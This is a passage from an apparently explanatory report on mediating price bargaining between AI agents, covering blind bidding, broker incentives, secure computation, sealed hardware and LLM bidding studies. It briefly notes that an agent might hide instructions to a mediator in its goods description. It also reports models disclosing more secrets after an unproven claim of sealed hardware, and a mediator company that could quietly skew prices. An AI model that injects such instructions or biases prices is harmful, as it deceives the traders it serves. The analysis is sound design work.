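Gertner and Miller also observed that a party that suggests an escrow may look as if it has a weak case, so neither side suggests one even when both would benefit. For this reason, they wanted courts to provide escrows by default. A marketplace for AI agents could likewise send every pair of traders to the mediator first, so that using it would signal nothing.

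Human mediators control information less mechanically. Jennifer Brown and Ian Ayres, in *Economic Rationales for Mediation* (1994), traced much of the value of mediation to the mediator meeting privately with each side and passing on only part of what they learn. Gertner and Miller thought this might protect disputants much as an escrow does. But they said a complete argument would have to explain why disputants would be honest with the mediator and what the mediator's incentives were, and they knew of no one who had supplied one.

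### Blind bidding in practice

Businesses soon offered a service similar to an escrow. In 1995, according to Government Technology's *Virtual Arbitration*, the trial lawyer Charlie Brofman was stuck in a dispute over an insurance claim. He and his opponent each wrote down a secret figure and gave it to a court clerk, who was to give a thumbs-up if the figures were within a few thousand dollars of each other and otherwise destroy them. The figures were within $1,000 of each other, and the lawyers split the difference. Brofman later co-founded Cybersettle, which offered the same procedure online.

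Its customers were mostly insurers and lawyers. According to Pinsent Masons' *On line mediator settles 125 million dispute*, the insurer submitted three offers and the claimant's lawyer three demands, one per round. Software compared them round by round and split the difference as soon as an offer met a demand. Under the procedure in the company's patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, the parties agreed in advance to be bound by the result.

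New York City began using Cybersettle in February 2004. The city faced about 24,000 claims a year and expected to put 9,000 of them through the system in the first year, according to PropertyCasualty360's *New York City Settling Claims Via The Web* (2004). In about 90 days, it reached 200 settlements averaging a little over $11,000. Similar claims that went to litigation cost about $27,500, and the city counted the difference as savings. This probably overstates the benefit, because in Gertner and Miller's model the weakest cases settle through an escrow, and they would have cost less than average anyway.

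Use also seems to have fallen well short of the plan. *Online Dispute Resolution* (2015), a report for the Civil Justice Council of England and Wales, said that just over 1,200 New York claims had been submitted, with a claimed settlement rate of 66% within 30 days. It repeated the assertion that Cybersettle had handled more than 200,000 claims worth over $1.6 billion, but described the company's status as unclear. Some rival services had closed after Cybersettle obtained its patent.

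Other users kept to small disputes. *Computers step in for lawyers at GE* (Sanchez, 2011) describes a trial in Italy in which General Electric's oil and gas division used blind bidding for cases under $65,000. Each side submitted three figures, and the two sides split a $500 filing fee if they settled. In February 2019, blind bidding software helped to settle an English small claim over a teacher's training fees after more than three months of open offers had failed, according to infolaw's *Smart settlement*.

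### Why the bids were not honest

Michael Aaronson, who headed New York's claims bureau, told Government Technology that with blind bids "we can give our best number without fear". In open talks, the city had worried that its top figure would become the starting point for any later litigation. Blind bidding removes that worry because a failed bid stays secret. But when the bids cross, every extra dollar in the city's offer adds 50 cents to the settlement.

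The theorem also applies to mediators. If a mediator uses the midpoint rule, the $80 buyer facing an honest seller still does best by reporting $53.33. Without a subsidy, no mediator can raise the gains in the running example above $14.06 per encounter.

Extra rounds make honesty even less attractive. Suppose the seller honestly repeats its cost in each of three rounds, while the buyer, whose limit is $80, bids $20, then $40, then $60. The buyer's expected gain is $27, compared with $21.33 from its best single bid and $16 from an honest one. The honest seller expects to gain only $3, although more sales go through than with the buyer's best single bid. A seller that expects this will start high and come down slowly, so the two end up haggling through the software. Cybersettle set no limit on further sets of three rounds, and Aaronson said the city often continued if it felt it was still getting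 a response.

Gertner and Miller had recommended a single attempt, because a party that expects a second one will make an aggressive offer first and save the reasonable one for later. They thought another attempt made sense only after the parties had learned something new, for instance by exchanging documents before the trial.

Some services also settled cases in which the bids nearly met. Most of them allowed a gap of 30%, according to Gabuthy and Marchand's *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?* (2004). Gabuthy and Marchand tested this allowance on 160 participants, who traded as buyers and sellers for 40 rounds. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's, the seller's bid set the price. In half of the sessions, the pair also traded at the midpoint of their bids when the seller's bid was up to 30% above the buyer's.

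Without the allowance, the buyer's bid had no effect on the price, and buyers bid only about 5% below their true values. With it, they bid 27% below in the sessions where most pairs had a worthwhile deal, and the share of pairs that traded in those sessions fell from 76.5% to 69.2%. In sessions where the two sides' numbers overlapped more, the share rose slightly, from 54.3% to 57.8%. Over all sessions, the allowance made almost no difference to the share that traded (63.5% with it and 65.4% without), but with it only 39.1% of pairs made bids that crossed without its help. The traders had adjusted their bids to account for the allowance. An AI mediator that found a compromise between close reports would probably have the same effect.

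### A mediator that wants a profit

The mediator so far has had no stake in the outcome, but Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a broker who buys from the seller, sells to the buyer and wants to make as much profit as possible. In the running example, a sale covers the rents that keep both sides honest only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $50. The broker allows only those sales and keeps the surplus from them, which a disinterested mediator would use to subsidize sales with narrower gaps.

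The broker can do this with a rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy. It charges the buyer the seller's reported cost plus $50 and pays the seller the buyer's reported value minus $50. A $90 buyer and a $20 seller would trade, with the buyer paying $70, the seller receiving $40 and the broker keeping $30. An $80 buyer and a $40 seller would not trade. One encounter in eight ends in a sale, and total gains fall to $8.33 per encounter, of which the broker keeps $4.17.

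A simpler broker could post a price for each side without asking for any reports. It would earn the most, an average of $3.70 per encounter, by charging the buyer $66.67 and paying the seller $33.33.

Both the $25 rule and the $50 rule are truthful, voluntary and unsubsidised, so these properties do not protect traders from a greedy mediator. Secrecy can even help such a mediator, because a trader who hears "no deal" cannot tell whether the refusal was needed to keep everyone honest or only protected the mediator's margin.

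A broker's knowledge of the market can make the losses much worse. The seller in the earlier example has a cost of $1 and faces buyers whose chance of valuing the good at *u* dollars or more is 10/*u*, for every *u* from $10 up to some maximum. If that maximum is $1 million, a profit-seeking broker that knows all this will charge $1 million and sell to one buyer in 100,000. The expected gain is about $10, compared with $124 under efficient trade. As the maximum rises, the share of the efficient gain that is achieved approaches zero. A 2025 paper by Hajiaghayi and others showed that, in general, a broker with full knowledge of the priors can leave the traders with no guaranteed share of first-best.

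Hajiaghayi, Peng and Shin (*Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker*, 2026) studied the opposite case, where the broker has seen one past buyer's value and one past seller's cost. When buyers and sellers come from the same population, as in a stock market, the broker quotes the higher of the two numbers to the buyer and the lower to the seller. They proved that this achieves at least 7/24, or about 29%, of the first-best gains from trade, which is the best possible guarantee for this rule. If the mediator instead posts one past number to both sides and keeps nothing, the guarantee rises to half of the first-best gains. When values only tend to be higher than costs, the broker's rule guarantees about an eighth.

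| Mediator in the running example | Encounters ending in a sale | Total gains | Mediator keeps | Traders keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful midpoint rule, no fee | 28% | $14.06 | $0 | $14.06 |
| Most profitable rule, prior known | 12.5% | $8.33 | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| Most profitable pair of posted prices | 11% | $7.41 | $3.70 | $3.70 |
| Prices taken from two past traders | 8% | $5.00 | $1.67 | $3.33 |

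Here, the poorly informed broker produces worse results for everyone, including itself. Its ignorance protects traders only against extreme priors, and only while it follows the simple rule. A platform that has collected thousands of reports has no reason to use only two of them unless competitors or a contract force it to. Traders should therefore settle the mediator's fee and rule together, before it sees any reports.

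A commission on each sale would tempt the mediator to break the $25 rule. If the reports were $60 and $45, it would earn nothing by refusing the trade, and both traders would welcome an exception. If it makes such exceptions regularly, the agents will learn to shade their reports more. A subscription that does not depend on the number of sales removes this temptation, provided the owners pay it before they know what a particular deal is worth to them.

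### Mediating between AI agents

Some recent work on AI agents proposes that the mediator step in before bargaining starts. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) treats the choice of agent as a game between the owners. In its first example, two owners preparing to bargain over a contract can each deploy an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second owner can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices.

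With the chosen payoffs, both owners pick the cheap model and the second adds the tool, which leaves each with 3.90. If both had chosen the expensive model without the tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, both owners still choose the cheap model, and their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The ban raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47 but leaves the second owner slightly worse off. A mediator that maximises the total may therefore favour one customer over another.

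In another example, the owners must choose between plain language and a structured format for their agents' messages. They prefer different formats, but both lose if the formats don't match. The mediator promises a large bonus to any owner who uses plain language while the other does not. Both then choose plain language whatever they expect the other to do, so the mediator never has to pay. This works because the mediator knows what each outcome is worth to the owners. When their values are private, as in price bargaining, the mediator has to pay the subsidy needed to get honest reports.

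Madmon and Tennenholtz also built a game from data on bargaining between language models, and showed that mediation could raise total welfare in it too. These mediators influence which agents the owners send. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to a mediator that collects the agents' reservation prices once they arrive.

### One company on every side

In Anthropic's office market, one company supplied every agent. A company in that position could also run the mediator, and could train its agents to report honestly and to accept a refusal without reopening the talks. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that restrictions on agents are practical where a platform controls their tools and connections, as such a company would for every agent. The company could also make mediation the default, which would remove the stigma of asking for it.

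But the company would hold both reservation prices and would rarely value its two customers equally, since a shop that sells every day is worth more to it than somebody who buys one bicycle. The $80 buyer and the $40 seller, for example, should trade at $56.67. If the company set the price at $60 instead, the buyer would conclude that the seller's cost was $50 and would notice nothing wrong. The company could also use reports from failed attempts. A selling agent that learned of the buyer's $80 could ask for $79 the next time they met. A buyer's owner who even suspected this would have a reason to report less than $80.

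An auditor could catch a consistent bias by sending in pairs of test traders with known reservation prices and comparing the resulting prices with those the published rule gives. This would work only if the company couldn't tell the tests from real customers, which is hard to ensure when it also runs the customers' agents. Using a mediator from a different company would reduce the conflict of interest, though an independent broker may still want a profit.

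A language model seems well suited to mediating deals that involve more than a price. Gertner and Miller suggested that the neutral agent could offer a menu of settlements with different conditions. Each party would rank them and name a price for each, and the agent would choose the highest-ranked one for which the offers crossed. A language model could draft such a menu from each side's description of what it needs, such as a later delivery date or a longer guarantee. The model's operator could also test it on thousands of invented pairs of traders before it was used, and erase its record of each deal afterwards.

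The main objection is that a mediator that listens to arguments gives agents a reason to make them. The $80 buyer's agent might claim that its principal can afford only $53.33, or hide instructions to the mediator in its description of the goods. If either worked, a more capable agent would get a better price, as it does in plain haggling. Explaining why a deal failed can also do harm. Under the $25 rule, if the mediator tells the $80 buyer that it missed a deal by less than $10, the buyer can infer that the seller's cost is between $55 and $65. Knowing that a sale would still create at least $15 of surplus, the buyer would go straight back to haggling.

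A safer design would have the language model turn each side's wishes into terms and prices, and leave the decision to a short conventional program that can output only a price or "no deal". The owners could read the program themselves, but they would still have to trust the company to run only that program and to keep no copy of what their agents told it.

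## Comparing prices in secret with cryptography or sealed hardware

Cryptography lets two agents run such a program jointly, without a company in the middle, so that each enters its own number and neither sees the other's. The idea goes back to a puzzle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer but neither will say how much they own. A buyer and a seller face the same puzzle when they want to know whether the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. The methods that grew out of Yao's puzzle are known as secure computation.

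### One comparison, step by step

The best-known method for two parties is the garbled circuit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, use it to settle a ransom between a criminal and a victim, who could hardly agree on a mediator. For an $80 buyer and a $40 seller under the midpoint rule, a version with sealed commitments would go like this:

1. The agents write the rule as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two binary digits into one. A whole-dollar price up to $100 takes seven digits. The circuit gives the midpoint if the buyer's number is at least the seller's, and "no deal" otherwise.
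2. Each agent sends the other a commitment to its number. This works like a sealed envelope, because the recipient cannot read the number and the sender can no longer change it. The circuit will check that the numbers the agents enter match their commitments.
3. The buyer's agent garbles the circuit. For every wire, it invents two long random codes, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. Each gate becomes a table of four locked entries, and the codes for its two inputs open only the entry that holds the code for the correct output. The agent sends these tables to the seller's agent, with the codes for its own digits (1010000 for $80), which look random to the recipient.
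4. The seller's agent needs the codes for its own digits (0101000 for $40). Asking for them openly would reveal its cost. But if the buyer's agent sent both codes for every digit, the seller's agent could try out one cost after another. They use a technique called oblivious transfer, in which the seller's agent obtains one code from each pair and the buyer's agent does not find out which.
5. The seller's agent opens one entry per gate until it holds the codes for the result. It sends these back to the buyer's agent, which can check them. Both now know that the price is $60.

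If the seller's cost had been $90, both would have learned only that there was no deal.

In the simplest version, the buyer's agent could cheat by garbling a different circuit, such as one that outputs the seller's cost. Zhang and colleagues use a stronger version, authenticated garbling, which lets each side detect any departure from the agreed procedure.

The circuit can also implement other rules. For the truthful version of the midpoint rule, the agents would add the $25 test and change the price formula. Some rules need a random choice, such as which side makes the offer. For these, Zhang and colleagues have each side enter a random string, and the circuit combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its string at random.

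### Making the result binding

In this example, the seller's agent sees the result first. From the price of $60 and its own cost of $40, it can work out that the buyer's number was $80. It could then break off, pretend the connection had failed, and ask for $79.

The cryptographer Silvio Micali addressed this problem in a 1990s patent, *Ideal electronic negotiations*. In its "blind negotiation", a buyer and a seller each enter a secret price. If the prices cross, both sides are committed to trade, normally at the midpoint. If not, each side learns only that the prices didn't cross. One of Micali's examples is an internet car dealer who dislikes bargaining at a distance because a caller with no intention of buying can find out the dealer's best price and pass it on.

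To make the result binding, both sides first sign an agreement to trade a named good at the average of their prices if the secret computation returns yes. The agreement includes an identifier for that negotiation, so nobody can attach the result to a different deal. The agents could also lock up the money beforehand, so that either can complete the sale alone after a yes.

The general methods that Micali drew on required most participants to be honest. Nobody can assume that when there are only two, so he added trustees. In the main design, each side splits its price into shares and gives one share to each trustee. The trustees compute the answer from the shares, and no small group of them can reconstruct a price.

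A second design needs only one trustee. The buyer and the seller set up a secret code for every possible price. The buyer sends the trustee the code for its price, and the seller sends a shuffled list that includes the codes for all the prices it would accept. The trustee checks whether the buyer's code is on the list without knowing which price any code stands for. The trustee can also be secure hardware.

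The patent's "invisible" trustees suit two bargaining agents best. The agents negotiate by themselves, and a trustee steps in only if one stops cooperating. The other agent can then ask the trustee to finish the negotiation, so the seller's agent would gain nothing by breaking off.

### The Danish sugar-beet exchange

The first large practical use of secure computation was a market with many traders. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes how Danish farmers used it in January 2008 to trade the right to deliver sugar beets. The European Union had sharply cut its support for growing beets, so these rights needed to move to the farms where beets were still most profitable.

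All the beets went to a single processor, Danisco. A farmer's bids would reveal how productive the farm was and how badly it needed the money, which Danisco could exploit when it renegotiated the contracts. But Danisco would not let the farmers run the exchange alone, partly because some contracts secured debts that farmers owed it. Hiring a consulting firm to run it would have been expensive, and none of the organisations involved wanted the responsibility of storing the bids.

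Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that built the system therefore jointly acted as the auctioneer. Each had its own computer and kept its keys on a password-protected USB stick. A program on each farmer's computer split every number in a bid into shares for the three computers and encrypted the shares.

To split the number 50, the program picks a line on a graph that starts at a height of 50 and has a random slope, say 7. The three computers receive the line's heights at the next three steps, 57, 64 and 71, as their shares. Any two shares reveal where the line starts, but a single one doesn't. The real system uses arithmetic that wraps around a large prime number, so that a single share gives no clue at all. Suppose another farmer's bid of 30 is split using a slope of −4, which gives shares of 26, 22 and 18. If each computer adds its two shares, the results are 83,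 86 and 89. These lie on a line that starts at 80, so the computers have added the two bids without seeing either.

They added up supply and demand in this way at each of 4,000 possible prices. They then found the price where the two matched by comparing the totals at the middle price, discarding the half of the range that could not contain it, and repeating this about 12 times.

In all, 1,229 farmers took part, and rights to about 25,000 tons of beets changed hands. Some farmers' computers took up to a minute to encrypt a bid. Bogetoft and colleagues did not time the real computation, because they thought it wrong to compute anything beyond what they had told the participants. In tests with random bids on the same three laptops, the computation took less than an hour and a half for 3,000 farmers.

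In a survey after the bidding, 78% of the farmers agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important, and 3% disagreed. Most of them probably didn't know how the system worked. The organisers also valued the system because nobody would see the bids, so they didn't have to negotiate over who could look at them or who would be to blame for a leak.

The system assumed that all three organisations would follow the procedure, and any two of them could have pooled their shares and read every bid. Assuming that everyone would follow the procedure was reasonable for organisations that worried the others might look at their bids but did not expect sabotage. It would be a poor assumption for two agents run by strangers on the internet, which need a protocol that stays secure when one side cheats, such as authenticated garbling.

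### Agents on their owners' devices

*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) applies these tools to agents that run on the user's phone or laptop and bargain over insurance and business supplies. Before the agents make any offers, they run an encrypted check of whether the buyer's maximum is at least the seller's minimum. The check returns only yes or no and takes 120 milliseconds on a fast device. If the answer is no, the talks end.

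The agents then haggle for up to ten rounds. Each offer comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the offer lies within the limits the agent's owner has set without revealing anything else. Each proof takes 80 milliseconds. Once the two offers are very close, the agents split the difference.

In simulations, 87% of negotiations succeeded, compared with 76% for a system that ran entirely on remote servers, and they took less than half as long. Without the feasibility check, the success rate fell by eight percentage points. Some of that difference may arise because the check removes hopeless cases from the count, which raises the success rate. Users also trusted the agents 27% more, but this came from seeing a record of the agents' decisions, not from the encryption.

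The proofs protect the agent's owner more than the other side. They can show that an agent stayed within its authority, but a buyer with a limit of $80 can attach a valid proof to an offer of $20.

Knowing that a deal is possible also does not guarantee one. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of language models that bargained over a single good after learning only that some price would benefit both. With four messages to exchange, two copies of GPT-5.1 agreed 70% of the time. With six, two copies of Grok 4.7 agreed 80% of the time. Telling both sides the exact value and cost raised these rates to 93% and 100%, but made the division of the gains much less even.

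In one failure between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the seller had a cost of $35 and the buyer had a value of $41.40. The seller opened at $70, the buyer offered $32, and the seller came down to $55. The buyer then accepted, although it had written in its reasoning that it should refuse, and a safeguard cancelled the sale because the buyer would have lost $13.60. If two agents are going to compare their numbers under encryption anyway, it seems better to let the same computation set the price.

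### Sealed hardware

Cryptography suits short calculations, such as comparing two numbers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) notes that running a generative model under encryption still takes a lot of computation. This matters when agents also have to read documents or discuss delivery terms.

A trusted execution environment can run such models efficiently. It is a sealed part of a processor that keeps its data hidden even from the machine's owner. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists versions from Intel, AMD and ARM. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. Before sending any secrets, each owner can check that this is the program both sides agreed on. Roy and Singh's agents exchange attestations at the start of each session, which takes 45 milliseconds.

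A model running in sealed hardware can still reveal secrets in its output, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* adds a filter that looks for sensitive information in the output and rewords it.

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a box for selling inventions. An inventor has to explain an idea before an investor will pay for it, but the investor could then use the idea without paying. In their design, the inventor's agent explains the idea to the investor's agent inside the sealed hardware. If the agents agree, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes the whole conversation, whereas a human investor couldn't forget the idea on request.

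In their model, the two agents split equally the value the investment adds. An invention worth $100 with the investor's help and $40 without it would sell for $70. Real agents make mistakes, so the buyer sets a maximum payment and the seller's agent can reject an offer that is too low.

Attackers sometimes break into sealed hardware. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several hardware providers and estimate how valuable a secret this could protect. If each provider that joins in a theft has a 50% chance of being caught, and getting caught costs $1 million, one provider could be trusted with a secret worth up to $1 million. If three providers had to conspire to steal it, the limit would be $21 million.

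Bogetoft and colleagues rejected a single sealed machine for the sugar-beet exchange because the organisations would have had to agree on whom to trust to install it, update it and back it up. The researchers thought it more natural for each organisation to use secure hardware to protect its own part of a joint computation. Attestation reduces the need to trust whoever maintains a shared machine, but users still rely on the chip's manufacturer and on anyone with physical access to the machine.

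A language model inside the box also has no direct way of knowing that it is there. It depends on what the text it receives tells it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models from several companies respond to this evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent whose counterpart asked for technical details, and a judge model scored how much it disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). These were the averages over ten inventions and 2,000 runs:

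| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in sealed hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in sealed hardware, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It is in sealed hardware, and the attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It is in sealed hardware, but the attestation check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than after the bare claim. After a successful check, seven models disclosed more than after the bare claim, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rose from 0.24 to 0.64. The other three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, which fell from 0.75 to 0.22. Owners should worry most about the bare claim, because a dishonest host could easily make it and it raised disclosure by almost half.

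The experiment used no real sealed hardware, and the checks returned invented results. It also treated disclosure as a measure of how safe the agent thinks it is, although an agent may have other reasons to hold back. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, agents that could negotiate in such a protected setting formed fewer and weaker alliances, although Bottazzi and Park had expected them to form more.

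For price bargaining, the owner can avoid the problem by having an ordinary program, instead of the model, check the attestation's signature and release the reservation price only if the signature is valid.

### Secret numbers can still be false

Neither encryption nor sealed hardware makes buyers and sellers enter their true limits. Under the midpoint rule, a buyer who values the item at $80 and faces an honest seller still does best to enter $53.33, however well the system hides it. Micali's patent allows for this by defining the seller's reservation price as one at which she is willing to sell now, which need not be the lowest she would ever accept.

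Secrecy does remove one reason to misreport. The Danish farmers might have changed their bids for fear of how Danisco would later use them, and encryption addressed that fear. They had little other reason to misreport in so large a market, but a lone buyer and seller can still misreport to try to get a better price.

The rule therefore has to be truthful before anyone encrypts it, and this is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues present their ransom rule as making honesty the best strategy for both sides. If the victim's number is at least the attacker's, the victim recovers the data and pays, on average, half of its own number. Under this rule, an honest seller in the running example with a cost of $40 would have to sell to a buyer with a value of $60 for an average of $30. Averaged over all encounters, this seller would lose $3 by being honest but gain $1 by claiming a cost of $80.

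The same problem arises inside sealed hardware, where an agent can examine an invention but not a reservation price. Stephenson and colleagues observe that a buyer might deliberately give its agent a low budget to force the price down, although they think the seller could respond by disclosing less.

Cryptography also cannot stop the agents from trying again after a failed deal. A mediator can decline to run the $25 rule twice, but two agents whose circuit returns "no deal" can run a second one that tests for any gap at all. A marketplace or the agents' owners would have to forbid the second run.

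### What the answers reveal

Even if the computation is perfect, both sides must learn its result. Micali's patent points out that when the result is the midpoint of their two prices, each side can work out the other's price, which matters if they will deal again.

To reveal less about the two reports, the circuit could draw the price at random from anywhere between them instead of taking the midpoint. The average price would stay the same, so traders who care only about average gains would have the same incentives as before. But an $80 buyer who paid $60 could be certain only that the seller's report was no higher than $60. A posted price reveals even less, since a sale at $50 shows only that both sides accepted $50.

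A test that reveals no price can leak more if an agent can repeat it. Suppose the seller always enters its true cost of $40, and the buyer's agent can enter any number without having to buy. The agent tries $50 and gets a yes, then $25 and gets a no. Each answer halves the remaining range. After seven tests, the agent knows the cost is between $39.84 and $40.63. At the speed of Roy and Singh's check, this takes less than a second.

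Even one test gives the buyer valuable information. Suppose a buyer who values the item at $80 can make one final offer, which the seller accepts if it covers the cost. Without any tests, the buyer's best offer is $40, for an expected gain of $16. One well-chosen test, at $26.67, raises the expected gain to $21.33. Two tests raise it to $25.60, and seven raise it to $31.75, which is almost all the gain the trade can produce.

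A fee could discourage this, but it would have to exceed $5.33 to stop the $80 buyer from running even the first test. A fee that large on every comparison would drive away many honest traders. Charging only for attempts after the first makes more sense.

Binding bids work better, because a buyer that enters $50 as a test may have to buy the good. But the buyer could still start low and raise its bid after each refusal, as with blind bidding, so the marketplace also has to limit the number of attempts.

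A limit on attempts works only if agents cannot return under new names. An encrypted comparison needs both agents, so the seller's agent can count the tests it has answered for each item and stop after too many. But strangers could then use up the seller's tests without meaning to buy. Requiring a deposit from each new buyer would make this expensive.

### What haggling reveals

Agents that exchange a series of offers also leak information through the timing and size of those offers, even if every offer comes with a flawless zero-knowledge proof. Roy and Singh acknowledge that a quick reply suggests the terms are acceptable and that large concessions followed by small ones point to the agent's limit, but their measure of privacy doesn't include these leaks.

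*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a secret budget of $3,000 for health insurance. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The insurer can see that the offers are levelling off just below $3,000.

Rani measured this leak by simulating 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000 and training three kinds of prediction program to guess the budget from the agent's behaviour. The programs came within $300 of the budget 82% to 83% of the time. Always guessing the middle of the range would succeed about 10% of the time.

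Rani's remedy is to add a random amount to each offer. The amounts shrink as the rounds go on, and the agent never offers more than its budget. The programs' success rate fell to between 33% and 40%. A program that adapted to the randomness succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 33% for the program it was based on.

With this protection, the share of negotiations that succeeded fell from 97% to 90%, and reaching agreement took about 1.4 times as long. The agreed price also rose slightly, from 89% of the budget to 91%. Rani counts the higher price as an improvement, but a buyer would not.

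The simulated agents' budgets were unusually easy to infer because the agents followed a fixed formula that raised their offers to the full budget in the final round. The observer was also passive, whereas a real seller could make offers designed to test the buyer's limit or compare several negotiations with the same buyer. The rule against offers above the budget can reveal it too, since an observer may notice that the offers never exceed a certain figure. Rani recommends capping offers at a higher, public number instead, but an agent that did so might offer more than its owner can pay.

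When each agent enters a single number into a joint computation, there are no concessions for anyone to study. The agents can also agree to announce every result after the same delay, so that the timing reveals nothing.

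## Getting agents and their principals to report true prices

Encryption and sealed hardware protect a reported price but don't ensure that it is true. Even when the rules make honesty an agent's best strategy, the agent may not recognize this, or may not know what the good is worth to its principal. The principal may also have deliberately given it a false figure.

### Agents that misplay a truthful auction

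In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding its true value is best whatever the others do. VCG payments make truthful reporting a dominant strategy for the same reason.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested whether language models bid this way. They ran 30 auctions with each of two older open models from Meta, the small Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 4 Scout. Each auction had three bidders with private values, such as 40, 65 and 90. In all 60 auctions, the bidder with the highest value won. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was always exactly 90. Llama 3.1 8B bid its exact value in only one of its 30 auctions, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

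Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of honesty does not automatically carry over to the agents that use it. A firm that switched models without testing the new one could change how honestly its agents bid and would not notice by looking at who won.

The warning seems right, but the test was easy. The second-highest value was 65, and any bid above that would win at the same price, so Llama 3.1's errors did not reduce its payoff. The winner's value also appears to have been 90 in every trial, so Llama 4 Scout answered the same question correctly 30 times. Scout had looked less truthful in an earlier run because the researchers' software took the first number in each answer as the bid instead of the last.

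Small errors would also cost little in the running example. Under the truthful midpoint rule, a buyer whose report is off by *e* dollars loses about *e*²/200 dollars on average, or 12.5 cents for a $5 error. Shading out of habit costs more, since an $80 buyer that reports $53.33 loses $3.56 of its expected $15.13.

Some truthful rules make the best choice easier to see than others do. The economist Shengwu Li proposed a test for this in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). A strategy is *obviously* dominant if, at any point where a player might abandon it, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it. Honest bidding in a sealed second-price auction fails the test, because a bidder with a value of 90 might gain nothing by bidding 90, while a bid of 70 might win at a price of 10. To see why 90 is still the better bid, the bidder has to compare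 the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

Suppose instead that the price rises on a clock and bidders drop out. A bidder who drops out at 60 gains nothing, and one who stays in until 90 cannot do worse. Li's laboratory subjects made far fewer mistakes with the clock than with sealed bids, although the two auctions should end the same way. Language models seem to have the same difficulty. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4 models, and the bids were closer to the theory in obviously truthful formats. Bids also improved a great deal when prompts explained how to think about changing a bid.

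A posted price of $50 passes Li's test, because a buyer with a reservation price of $80 gains nothing by refusing and cannot lose by accepting. The truthful midpoint rule fails it, because an agent must either do some algebra or trust the mediator's advice to conclude that honesty is best. This is another reason to prefer posted prices when the agents are weak. A simpler remedy, which works under any truthful rule, is for the owner to have a few lines of ordinary code copy the reservation price into the report, so that the language model never decides what to bid.

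### Structure without a truthful rule

Albayaydh and Zhao also tested how much a fixed format helps when agents bargain. Two agents had to divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One valued A twice as highly as B, and the other had the opposite preference. Total value was highest if each agent took all of the good it preferred. An even split of both goods would achieve 75% of that maximum.

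In the first condition, the agents talked freely. In the second, they had to put each offer in a fixed format. The third used the same format, and a program sent back any message that broke its rules. Each condition had 30 trials per model.

| | Free talk | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: deals reached | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: share of possible value in those deals | 75% | 76% | 78% |
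| Llama 4 Scout: deals reached | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout: share of possible value in those deals | 76% | 84% | 83% |

The advantage in deals reached is smaller than it looks. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three Llama 3.1 8B conversations that had apparently ended without a deal and found that two had ended in agreement, but the agents had not written "ACCEPT" where the software expected it. The true deal rate for free talk is therefore about 97%.

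When the agents talked freely, they did about as well as if they had split everything evenly. The format helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades but barely helped Llama 3.1. The checks mainly made results more consistent, nearly halving the spread for Llama 3.1. Each model bargained only against copies of itself.

A third task failed. Three agents had six rounds to agree on how to divide five jobs, and each knew only its own costs. They agreed in 1 of 24 attempts before the researchers used up their daily quota. The researchers kept no transcripts. The planned comparison would not have worked anyway, because a coding error gave every condition the same instructions.

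### Agents that do not know the price

An agent that bargains perfectly still needs to know its principal's reservation price. Anthropic's Project Swap measured how much an agent can learn in a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. A Claude agent then went to an open trading floor to find each of them a book they would enjoy.

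The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could compare their rankings with their agents'. The agents put 61% of the 45 possible pairs in the same order as their owners, or about 27 pairs, compared with about 22 expected from guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It also found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

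Reservation prices are probably harder to learn than tastes. An agent may know that its owner prefers one novel to another without knowing whether the owner would pay $8 for either. In Anthropic's earlier Project Deal, where money changed hands, Claude also interviewed each participant before trading began.

The running example shows roughly how much this ignorance costs the buyer. Under the truthful midpoint rule, an agent that is unsure of its owner's value does best by reporting its average estimate. If the buyer's agent knows only that the value is between $0 and $100, it reports $50, and the buyer's expected gain falls from $7.03 to $3.13 per encounter. If the agent judged values about as accurately as the Claude agents judged books, the gain would be about $3.60.

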